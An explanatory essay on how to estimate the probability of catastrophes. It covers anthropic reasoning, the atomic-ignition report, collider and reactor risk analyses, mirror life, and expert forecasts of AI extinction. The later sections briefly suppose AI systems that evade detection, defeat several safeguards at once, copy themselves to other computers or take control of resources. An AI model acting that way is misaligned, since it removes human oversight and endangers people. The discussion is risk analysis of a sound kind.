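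The shadow is appealing partly because it resembles ordinary sampling bias. If someone fishes with a net that has six-inch holes and catches only long fish, they learn nothing about the number of short ones. In Thomas's variation, the person also knows that someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond. The net still can't catch a short fish, but its large holes are now strong evidence that the pond has no short fish. So the fact that someone could not have observed anything different doesn't settle what their evidence shows.

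If Thomas is right, the bounds on natural extinction need no correction. He argues that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treated the arrival of scientists as background knowledge, when it is evidence that humanity lasted long enough to produce them. Including this evidence in the calculation restores the original formula, e^(−μt), multiplied by a constant that doesn't affect the comparison between rates, even in the fixed-time model. The same change strengthens Tegmark and Bostrom's result, raising their 95% limit from 2.5 billion years to about 4.5 billion.

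Much of the disagreement has little practical effect for human extinction, because both methods put the natural risk well below 1 in 10,000 a year unless science developed on an almost fixed schedule.

Rose (2024) shared the paper in a post also titled *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, and Will Howard raised a different objection in the online discussion that followed. He imagined players who draw balls from a jar and die if they draw a red one. After many green balls, they must choose between one more draw and a fixed 10% chance of death. Howard argued that the survivors should not trust their run of green balls, because anyone who had drawn a red one would never have reached the choice. He withdrew the objection after simulating the game. Most survivors have jars with few red balls, and in the cases he tried, ordinary updating gave the best strategy.

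### What would rescue the shadow

The anthropic shadow still applies if people should treat their own existence as certain from the start. In *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an earlier web post that makes much the same case as Thomas, Toby Crisford tests this assumption with Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You pick one at random, pull the trigger and survive. You must then play again, but you may switch guns. If you treated your survival as certain from the start, you would learn nothing from surviving and have no reason to keep the same gun. But an outside observer would see that players who keep their gun have about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while those who switch have about one chance in 1,000.

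The same question comes up in *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026), a paper about whether the existence of life supports the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. The paper accepts that nobody should be surprised to find themselves in a world that contains life, but denies that this explains why life exists at all. Its main argument depends on treating the existence of life as evidence.

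Another way to defend the shadow is to suppose that a vast number of planets have life and face the same risk. Some would then survive even if the risk were very high, so we would learn little about it from the fact that there are survivors somewhere. But we would also have to explain why we are among them, and that depends on which observers we compare ourselves with. Philosophers call this group a reference class too, but its members are observers rather than past events.

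Two principles dominate this debate. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you should reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers. Under the *self-indication assumption*, your existence favours hypotheses on which there are more observers. In the comments on Rose's post, Trammell and Lukas Finnveden worked out what these principles imply in a small example. The chance that life ends after the first period is either 50% or 10%, both equally likely beforehand, and you find yourself alive in the second period. The table gives the resulting probability that the risk was 50%, and extends their example to a vast number of planets.

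| Assumption about observers | Probability that the risk was 50% |
|---|---|
| Self-indication | 36% |
| Self-sampling from everyone, one planet | 36% |
| Self-sampling from everyone, two planets | 39% |
| Self-sampling from everyone, a vast number of planets | 41% |
| Self-sampling only from people in the second period, a vast number of planets | 50% |

Only the last assumption makes survival worthless as evidence. The slightly higher figures of 39% and 41% come from the *Doomsday argument*, the claim that humanity probably has a short future because otherwise we would be living unusually early in its history. In these cases survival still lowers the probability that the risk is high, but by less.

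Crisford sees no good reason to compare ourselves only with observers at the same point in their planet's history. It isn't clear what "the same point" would mean for aliens. It could be the same number of years since their planet formed, since life began there, or since they learned to speak. He also points out that Bostrom, who helped develop the idea of the anthropic shadow, rejected the Doomsday argument elsewhere because it depends too heavily on the choice of group, a standard by which the anthropic shadow also fails.

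Recent work on these principles also gives the narrow group little support. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) proposes multiplying the probability that a particular person exists by the probability that a random draw from all observers would select that person. It argues that the choice of group then doesn't affect the important conclusions, as long as the group is large enough for the question. In the example with a vast number of planets, this formula would give the same 41% as self-sampling from everyone.

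Thomas himself assumes that if you know the chance of an event and have no special information about the outcome, your degree of belief should match that chance, even when the event affects how many people will exist. Some theories of self-sampling conflict with this. Their supporters would start with what someone should believe before knowing who they are, and then update when they find out. Thomas expects this assumption to be controversial, but he thinks it would be strange if ordinary reasoning about coin tosses depended on how many people the result might bring into existence.

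Earth's history may still be a biased sample of what happens on other planets. In 2007, Ćirković was asking partly how often catastrophes disrupt life across the galaxy, and the selection effect is real for that question. If most planets were far more dangerous than ours, their inhabitants would be less likely to survive and write about it. The star Tau Ceti, for instance, may have ten times as much comet and asteroid material around it as the Sun. Earth's long record is good evidence that Earth is fairly safe, but much weaker evidence about the safety of a planet orbiting Tau Ceti.

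Even if the shadow were real, it would also make little difference to estimates of the risk of nuclear war, because most nuclear wars would probably leave survivors. If one in ten killed everyone, which is a pessimistic assumption, the correction that Ćirković and colleagues propose would raise the estimate from 1.2% a year to about 1.3%. Starting the count in 1945 instead of 1946 changes the estimate much more.

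## Reasoning from mechanisms to events that have never happened

Past survival is little help in judging a danger that people are about to create. Before July 1945 nobody had set off an atomic bomb, so physicists had no past explosions from which to estimate the chance that one would ignite the atmosphere. But they could work out what would have to happen for such a fire to spread and check each step against known physics.

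### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the fear that a nuclear bomb might heat the air so much that nitrogen nuclei fused and released energy. That energy would heat the air next to it, and the reaction could travel around the world. Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, who ran the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*). Compton later said it would be better to live as slaves of the Nazis than to take such a chance (Inside Science, *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*).

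Hans Bethe, the head of theory at Los Alamos, estimated that the bomb would not get nearly hot enough to ignite the atmosphere. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so his estimate was based only on theory when the first test went ahead.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full calculation in a secret report a year later. A fire can spread only if each newly heated patch of air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. Where they were unsure about the gains, they chose the more dangerous assumption, for instance that nitrogen nuclei fuse far more easily than anyone expected. Hot electrons give off X-rays, which carry energy away because air is transparent to them. Even with these assumptions, the losses were greater than the gains at every temperature.

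The report's "safety factor", the rate of energy loss divided by the rate of energy gain, fell to a thin margin of about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees. But a bomb heats the air to only a few million degrees. By the report's figures, heating a large enough ball of air to the dangerous temperature would take the complete fission of more than 1,000 tonnes of bomb material, and the first bomb fissioned little more than a kilogram. A disaster would therefore have required the report to be wrong both about whether a bomb could start the fire and about whether the fire could keep going.

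Konopinski, Marvin and Teller still wanted more work done, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the fusion rates, and found that nitrogen fused less readily than the report had assumed. The measurements mattered more by then, because hydrogen bombs released up to 1,000 times as much energy as the first atomic bombs. The largest, a 50-megaton bomb that the Soviet Union exploded in 1961, did not ignite the atmosphere.

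The conclusion was right, but the evidence for it was weaker when people relied on it most. Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the physicists were then extrapolating further from known facts.

### Collisions that nature has already run

Physicists faced a similar question about two particle accelerators, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which opened in New York in 2000, and the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. Critics feared that a collision might trigger vacuum decay, make a small black hole that swallows the planet, or make a *strangelet*, a clump of unusual matter that converts ordinary nuclei into more of itself until nothing else is left of the Earth.

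Nobody could calculate these risks directly, because they depend on physics that the machines were meant to investigate. The safety reviews relied instead on cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space. They have been hitting the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, and many have more energy than an accelerator can supply. If such collisions destroyed planets, the Moon would probably no longer exist. The reviews could therefore use the precedent of these collisions to assess a disaster that had never happened, without knowing whether strangelets exist.

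Critics objected that cosmic rays hitting the Moon are not a close enough precedent for collisions in an accelerator. Whatever a cosmic ray makes when it hits the Moon flies on at great speed and might pass straight through, while two beams that meet head-on could leave something slow enough to stay. To estimate the risk from the RHIC accelerator, Arnon Dar and colleagues therefore looked at cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Any strangelets from those collisions would slow down in the galaxy's magnetic fields and end up in newly forming stars, which would then explode. From the observed number of exploding stars, Dar and colleagues put the risk below 2 in a billion for each year that RHIC ran.

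Tegmark and Bostrom reached a lower figure by a different method. They used planetary ages, allowing for selection effects, to calculate that natural disasters of this kind happen at most about once per billion years. The RHIC review had found that nature produces the relevant collisions at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators do. Dividing the natural rate by 1,000 gives a risk from accelerators of less than one in a trillion per year.

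Black holes needed a separate analysis for the LHC. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published it in 2008 as a series of three arguments, each meant to hold if the one before it failed:

- Several physical theories imply that such a black hole would evaporate almost at once.
- If it didn't evaporate, it would probably keep an electric charge. Cosmic rays would then have made similar black holes that stopped inside the Earth, and the Earth has survived.
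- If it were both stable and neutral, it would either take longer to consume the Earth than the Earth has left, or grow so fast that cosmic rays would already have destroyed the dense old stars known as white dwarfs and neutron stars. Astronomers can see that those stars have lasted.

The LHC has been colliding particles at record energies since 2010, and none of the three disasters has happened.

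### Fault trees and reactor cores

Engineers know roughly how often the pumps, valves and generators in a nuclear power station break, even if they have never seen enough of them break at once to melt a reactor's core. A *fault tree* combines those rates by working back from the accident through the failures that could cause it. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of failures that must all happen together, and adds the probabilities when any one failure would be enough. Adding is accurate as long as the probabilities are small.

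Suppose a reactor's core melts if its cooling stops, and the cooling can stop in two ways. In the first, the power station loses its outside electricity, which happens once in ten years, and both backup generators fail to start. Each fails one time in 100. Multiplying gives 1/10 × 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000 a year. In the second, a large pipe bursts, with a chance of 1 in 1,000 a year, and the emergency pump fails, which it does one time in 100. Multiplying these also gives 1 in 100,000 a year. Adding the two results gives a 1 in 50,000 chance of a meltdown each year.

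Multiplying in this way assumes the failures are independent, and often they aren't. Two generators may be in the same basement, burn fuel from the same tank or depend on the same careless mechanic. Suppose one in ten of a generator's failures has a cause that also stops every other generator. The table shows the yearly chance of losing both outside power and every generator.

| Backup generators | All failures independent | One failure in ten has a shared cause |
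|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 9,300 |
| Three | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |

A third generator would make this accident 100 times rarer if the generators failed independently, but with the shared cause it makes almost no difference. An analyst who overlooks such causes will think a plant with many backups is far safer than it is.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first large-scale use of fault trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). The study also used *event trees*, which start from an initial failure, such as a burst pipe, and trace what happens if each safety system works or fails. Its team, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, examined two American reactors and estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.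 American commercial reactors had by then run for only about 200 reactor-years without a melt, which by the 3/n rule could exclude only risks above 1.5% per reactor per year.

In 1978 a panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis approved of the study's method but found its stated margins of error much too narrow, and could not tell whether its probabilities were too high or too low. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its support for the study's summary. Two months later, part of a reactor's core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators, misled by their instruments, turned down the emergency water supply. Rasmussen's team had not studied that reactor, but they had identified small leaks and human error as important causes of meltdowns.

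American reactors had run for about 500 reactor-years by then. At 1 in 20,000, the chance of a core melt in that time was about 2.5%, so either the industry had been unlucky or the estimate was too low. The later American record fits the estimate better. No other commercial reactor in the United States has had a core melt since, and at that rate the chance of at least one in about 5,000 reactor-years would be 22%.

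The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, long enough to expect one core melt at Rasmussen's rate. Leaving aside partial melts in some early reactors, five cores have melted in three accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986, and three reactors at Fukushima in 2011. If the five melts were independent, the chance of five or more would be about 1 in 270. But a single tsunami flooded most of Fukushima's backup generators and electrical equipment, so it makes more sense to count accidents, and the chance of three or more is about 8%. Chernobyl's design was also very different from the ones Rasmussen's team examined. The estimate was probably too low by a factor of a few, which is a respectable result for an accident that no US commercial plant had yet had.

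### A bacterium that nobody has made

Many molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use right-handed amino acids and left-handed sugars. Chemists have made mirror versions of some proteins and of DNA, but nobody has made a mirror cell.

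In December 2024 Katarzyna Adamala and 37 colleagues, some of whom had hoped to create mirror cells, warned in *Science* against creating them. *Confronting risks of mirror life* also argues from known mechanisms. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, and in laboratory studies mirror proteins are hard for enzymes to cut up and often provoke only a weak antibody response. Viruses that infect bacteria could not reproduce inside a mirror cell, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria would have trouble digesting one. A mirror bacterium might find enough to eat, because some nutrients have no handedness. If all this holds, it could infect people, animals and plants that have little defence against it, and spread through the environment with few natural enemies.

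The weakest steps in the argument are about how the whole organism would behave. A mirror bacterium might grow too slowly on the available food, or be unable to invade living tissue. Adamala and colleagues gave no probability. They thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. They asked scientists not to make one, and funders not to pay for it, unless strong new evidence showed it would be safe. They did not want to stop work on mirror molecules, some of which may make useful drugs.

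This argument is harder to settle than the one about burning air. Konopinski and his colleagues could assume the worst at every step because they were trying to show that the fire would go out even then. Pessimistic assumptions can't establish a danger in the same way, because the result may depend on those assumptions. They can still show that nobody yet has a good argument for safety.

Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss where research should stop, but they disagreed about intermediate steps, such as making a mirror version of the ribosome, the machinery that builds a cell's proteins. A mirror ribosome would help chemists make drugs but would also bring a mirror cell closer. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. In January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists listed mirror life among its reasons for the new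 setting of its Doomsday Clock, and complained that countries still had no coordinated plan for it.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

An analysis like these gives the chance of disaster only if its reasoning is correct. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, add the other possibility with a standard rule of probability:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

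X is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the argument is sound. P(X|A), the figure a safety report gives, is the chance of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is the chance if it is flawed.

Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. It looks careful, so you give it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, but if it does, you think the risk is 1 in 10,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in 10 million, to your estimate of the risk. This is 100 times the reported figure and makes up nearly all of the total, so lowering the reported figure would hardly change the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a talk in which Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for the LHC, but no human argument is reliable enough to justify acting on a number that small.

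A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially harsh. From the papers that medical journals retract, one study estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be withdrawn if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues divide the possible mistakes into three kinds, which gives:

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations correct)

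Lord Kelvin's theory was incomplete when he estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it from within. The designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb had adequate theory in 1954, but their model left out an important reaction involving lithium-7. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software produced data in imperial units and another read it as metric.

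The RHIC risk estimate of less than 2 in a billion took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the reported risk. Ord and colleagues also point out that the reviewers ignored selection effects, a flaw nobody noticed for five years. On Thomas's account of survival, this was hardly a flaw. The physicist Adrian Kent found misprinted probabilities in versions of the analysis, and those errors are harder to dispute.

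Ord and colleagues asked how confident someone would have to be in the LHC's safety to accept the risk that it would destroy the Earth. Suppose society would tolerate an expected 1,000 deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the chance of destroying the Earth had to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. If the safety case had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, then the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues saw no basis for an estimate that low without a further argument. But even if the safety case were flawed, the LHC would still have to make a black hole, and the black hole would have to last and grow quickly. Someone who thinks each of those is unlikely could reasonably estimate a chance below 0.15%, though they would have to give reasons that don't depend on the flawed argument.

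The rule lowers alarming estimates as well as raising reassuring ones, because doubt about an argument moves the estimate towards what you would believe without it. Suppose an argument gives a 90% chance of catastrophe, you think it has a 40% chance of being unsound, and you would otherwise put the risk at 5%. The combined estimate is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4, or 56%. If the argument's figure is already close to your other estimate, the doubt makes little difference. Figures such as one in a billion change so much because almost any other estimate is higher.

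One objection is that the rule would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of a mechanism by which dropping a pencil would do so, which makes holding on to it seem just as dangerous. Much therefore depends on P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, which no safety report supplies. Physicists could describe how a strangelet disaster would unfold, so they had some reason to assign this probability a higher value for strangelets than for pencils.

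The practical remedy is to add arguments that would not all fail for the same reason, as Giddings and Mangano tried to do. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. As with the two generators, a shared cause of failure would make the combined figure too low, and here that cause could be a mistake about gravity.

### Pathways to an AI catastrophe

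Researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) complains that people usually describe the danger vaguely, without saying how today's systems would lead to a catastrophe. He draws a causal chain for each of six dangers, including cyberattacks and both sudden and gradual loss of control. In the chain for weapons, the hazard is a model with dangerous knowledge, the event is the release of a weapon made with its help, and the consequence is mass injury and death. He compares each danger with a historical case but doesn't assign probabilities to the steps.

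*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* doesn't give a probability either. Its main example of a pathway has six arrows, leading from a harmful process that involves AI, through increasingly widespread damage, to a point where people can neither intervene nor recover. Each arrow needs its own evidence. Showing that a model can find weaknesses in software supports an early arrow, but it is not evidence that humanity would fail to recover from the attacks that followed. But blocking one arrow closes only the pathways that depend on it.

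Other researchers do want numerical estimates. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should model systemic risks with state-of-the-art methods, but the code doesn't define those methods. Jackson and colleagues brought together 22 experts to discuss how to model these risks. In one existing approach, modelers break a scenario into steps, use past incidents for a baseline and ask experts how much AI would raise the probability of each step. Another approach uses a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it.

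Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that in catastrophic AI risk, "both the structure of scenarios and the values of key parameters are contested". A fault tree works well if engineers can list the ways a system fails, but nobody can do that for a general-purpose system. A model that covers only some of the scenarios may give just a lower bound on the total risk.

Most current models also treat their steps as independent. Jackson and colleagues think this is rarely justified, since an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably good at avoiding detection too. Suppose five safeguards each have a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail together is one in 100,000. If a system able to defeat one could defeat them all, the chance is one in ten. Modelling the connections is laborious, because ten quantities have 45 pairs that might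 be related, and experts would have to guess how most of those pairs are related. Some projects have used language models in place of scarce experts, so the technology being assessed helps to estimate its own risk.

The hardest problem is checking the estimate. Rasmussen's could be checked against events within four years, and insurers can compare a flood model with records of floods. A model of AI catastrophe can't be compared with past catastrophes of that kind because there are none, and its purpose is to prevent them. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a model separately, measuring how much its result changes when the inputs change, and building several models on different assumptions. Two of these models could produce very different estimates of the expected damage and still identify the same safeguard as the one that would reduce it most.

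## Expert forecasts and the choice of comparison cases

When neither the historical record nor a known mechanism shows how likely a disaster is, people who want a probability usually ask experts. The experts' estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more, partly because they start from different past cases.

### A tournament about the year 2100

The best-known attempt to collect such forecasts is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock co-founded, recruited 169 people and had them debate from June to October. The tournament ended a month before the release of ChatGPT. Some participants were experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war or disease. The others were *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about events less than two years away.

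*The Extinction Tournament*, a web essay about the results, gives the two definitions the forecasters used. A "catastrophe" had to kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. "Extinction" meant fewer than 5,000 people were left.

Tournaments normally reward accuracy, but forecasts that run to 2100 cannot be scored in time to award prizes. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments suit the subject badly, because feedback is slow and early events that stand in for later ones are hard to find. The organisers therefore paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and correctly predicted what other participants would say.

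The table gives the median forecasts for 2100.

| Event by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that experts and superforecasters differed most on AI and least on nuclear war. This is true in percentage points, but the experts' extinction forecasts were between seven and eight times the superforecasters' for both dangers. People who gave high figures for one danger also tended to give high figures for the others, which suggests that a general outlook on risk explains part of the gap.

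The forecasts also vary enormously, which the medians don't show. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the tournament's data, leaves out the people who put the risk at exactly zero. Even among the rest, the lowest forecast is about one in 100 billion by 2100.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of debate, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. Some participants later blamed the format. One remembered spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, then often waiting more than a week for comments and having forgotten the details by the time they came. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who already disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance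 of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds.

The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated existential risk as a priority. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Specialists willing to spend months arguing about human extinction probably take it more seriously than their colleagues do, so 6% can't be taken as the view of scientists in general.

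The wording of a question can matter even more. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds ("1 in so many") put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. The odds version may have come with examples of very unlikely events, which would account for some of the difference. An institute staff member expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities. But even a tenfold effect would be larger than the gap between the experts and the superforecasters.

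### How the first forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports that both groups had badly underestimated progress in AI. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this outcome a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Both groups also overestimated progress in climate technology. The superforecasters expected a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

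On these questions the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on hydrogen. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but the typical individual forecaster did no better than assuming that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. These assumptions did well partly because many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen. Assuming no change would also give the right forecast for an unprecedented disaster every year until it happened.

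The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts to trust. But it found no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of the long-term risks, so the early results give no reason to favor either the 6% or the 1% estimate.

The surprise about AI progress did count against the sceptics to some extent, by their own reasoning. The superforecasters more than quadrupled their forecasts of extinction through AI when the organisers asked them to suppose that very advanced AI would arrive by 2070. Their low figures therefore depended partly on expecting AI to develop slowly. But a fourfold rise would still leave their forecasts below the experts', and progress on mathematics problems is weak evidence of whether people will keep control of the systems that solve them.

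In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started a continuing panel of AI specialists, economists and policy researchers, with superforecasters and members of the public for comparison. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that outperforms professionals in the top tenth of their field, in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median forecast for the year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. In a survey that followed the 2022 tournament and used a different definition, the median superforecaster had given AGI a 13% chance by 2070.

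Forecasts of what panellists will agree on are easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute launched the panel with *Introducing LEAP*, then had to correct its account of one result after readers pointed out that a forecast of how many panellists will later choose a description of AI progress is not the probability that the description will be true. If everyone is 60% sure that progress will be slow, the best forecast of the eventual vote may be close to 100% or close to 0%, because by then the panellists will know what happened.

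### Ord's estimates

Toby Ord published the most widely quoted set of individual estimates in 2020. They cover the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century.

| Source of the risk | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| All natural hazards, including asteroids and supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
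| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| AI that does not share human values | 1 in 10 |
| Man-made risks nobody has foreseen | 1 in 30 |
| Other man-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

Ord could base the figure for natural hazards on evidence such as humanity's long survival and the frequency of large asteroid impacts. The larger figures are mostly judgement. For AI, he started from surveys in which researchers gave roughly an even chance that machines would outperform people at almost every task within the century. His estimate of 1 in 10 for AI therefore implies about a 1 in 5 chance of existential catastrophe if such machines arrive. His estimates assume that people will increase their efforts to reduce the risks, and he says they would otherwise have been substantially higher.

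Ord says his figures are the right order of magnitude and that each could easily be off by a factor of three. That margin seems too narrow for the largest ones. His figure for nuclear war is close to the superforecasters' 0.074%, but they put extinction through engineered pandemics at about 0.01%, more than 300 times lower than his 1 in 30. Ord's estimate also includes permanent collapse and covers about twenty more years, but those differences can hardly explain most of the gap.

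*Extinction of the human species* says it would be reasonable to regard Ord's estimates as partly guesswork, and notes that the philosopher David Thorstad thinks the ones for climate change and engineered pandemics are too high. It also notes that a 2008 survey of specialists produced a similar total, a 19% chance of extinction by 2100. But Ord's institute in Oxford ran the survey, and people who work together tend to influence each other's numbers, so the survey supports his estimates less than it appears to.

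### Which past cases resemble advanced AI

Forecasters often advise starting from a base rate and then adjusting it. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff tried to find one for human extinction caused by AI that is generally more capable than people. No such AI had existed, so he collected several reference classes that it might belong to. His estimate of the chance of extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he interpreted and combined them.

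| What he compared advanced AI with | Weighted average | A reason to doubt the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A more intelligent species appearing among others | 6.7% | Animals may die out for reasons that don't apply to AI |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% | People disagree about which inventions to count |
| Products with serious defects | 2.3% | A faulty car is very different from an AI with harmful goals |
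| Accidents involving AI so far | 0.07% | It takes an enormous extrapolation to get from these to extinction |
| Other alleged threats of extinction, such as asteroids | 0.005% | An asteroid can't plan or respond to people's defences |

The risk estimate for inventions depends heavily on how they are counted. No invention has caused human extinction, so Freitas-Groff used a formula similar to the rule of succession. After n threatening inventions without an extinction, the formula gives a probability of 0.5/(n + 1) that the next one will cause extinction. This is about 6% with seven inventions and 0.6% with 81, close to the two ends of the range he reports for this class. Counting dynamite, poison gas and the atomic bomb separately therefore gives a lower risk than counting them together as weapons.

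The method of averaging also affects the result. The ordinary average of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%, but their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 0.1%. For the comparison with intelligent species, using the geometric mean instead of the ordinary average lowers the result from 6.7% to 0.5%. Freitas-Groff calls the study rough and warns against treating it as definitive.

He also estimated the share of the resources now available to people that AI would come to control. Those estimates ranged from 5% to 60%, much higher than the estimates for extinction. AI could take control of resources without causing extinction, just as people have taken over much of the Earth's land without wiping out most other animals.

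Critics call this kind of argument "reference-class tennis" because each side can keep offering new comparisons that favour its own view. Freitas-Groff accepts the problem but thinks the exercise still helps, because it shows which comparison someone must rely on to reach a high or low figure. That seems right. Someone who puts the risk at 5% because of what humans did to large mammals has to explain why AI would compete with us in a similar way. If someone instead puts it near zero because past inventions were survivable, they have to explain why AI is like those inventions.

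A critic writing in 2026 complained that believers in AI catastrophe dismiss every such comparison by saying that AI is different. They answer a harmless record by saying that it doesn't include superintelligence, and a practical obstacle by saying that a sufficiently intelligent system would get around it. The critic argued that this leaves the danger so loosely specified that no evidence could count against it. The critic added that historians still disagree about what caused past events, even with full archives, so nobody should expect to predict a new kind of system by argument alone.

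One reader replied that the history of technology is a fairly good guide to how quickly AI will spread through the economy, but a poor guide to whether it could do all mental work. Electricity and television could not do that work, so their failure to replace people is little evidence of what AI could do. The reader also saw no better way to study loss of control than conceptual argument, but admitted that such argument easily goes wrong.

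The complaint is fair when nobody says what the difference is. A physicist in 1944 who said that an atomic bomb would be different could point to the measured energy of nuclear fission and calculate the bomb's effect on a city. To make an equivalent case about AI, a forecaster would name a feature, such as the ability to copy itself to other computers, explain how it raises the risk, and say which test result would lower the estimate.

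### Whether to use the numbers at all

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should set aside forecasts of the probability of extinction through AI. They see no past event similar enough to base a probability on, and no well-tested theory like the one for asteroid orbits, so they think only judgement is left. They also doubt that anyone has shown skill at judging risks of this kind, because forecasters usually earn their reputations on much more common events.

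Skill at forecasting rare events is hard to detect with a standard scoring method. The score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Suppose two people forecast 100 independent events that each have a 0.1% chance of happening. One correctly says 0.1% each time, and the other says 1%. There is a 90% chance that none of the events happens. In that case, the second person's scores add up to only 0.01, even though they exaggerated every risk tenfold. By comparison, a single forecast of 60% for an ordinary event that doesn't happen scores 0.36. A good score on everyday questions could therefore hide a large error about rare ones.

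A common reply is that anyone who ignores the numbers also assumes a probability. Suppose a $1 billion programme would cut the risk of a disaster by a tenth, and the disaster would cost $100 trillion. The programme breaks even when the chance of the disaster is 1 in 10,000. A government that weighs costs against expected losses and turns the programme down is acting as if the chance were lower.

The reply works against the view that doing nothing needs no justification. But it doesn't make the experts' figures any more reliable, and a government can reject a measure for other reasons, such as a duty not to restrict people on the basis of guesses. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would be worth having across a wide range of estimates.

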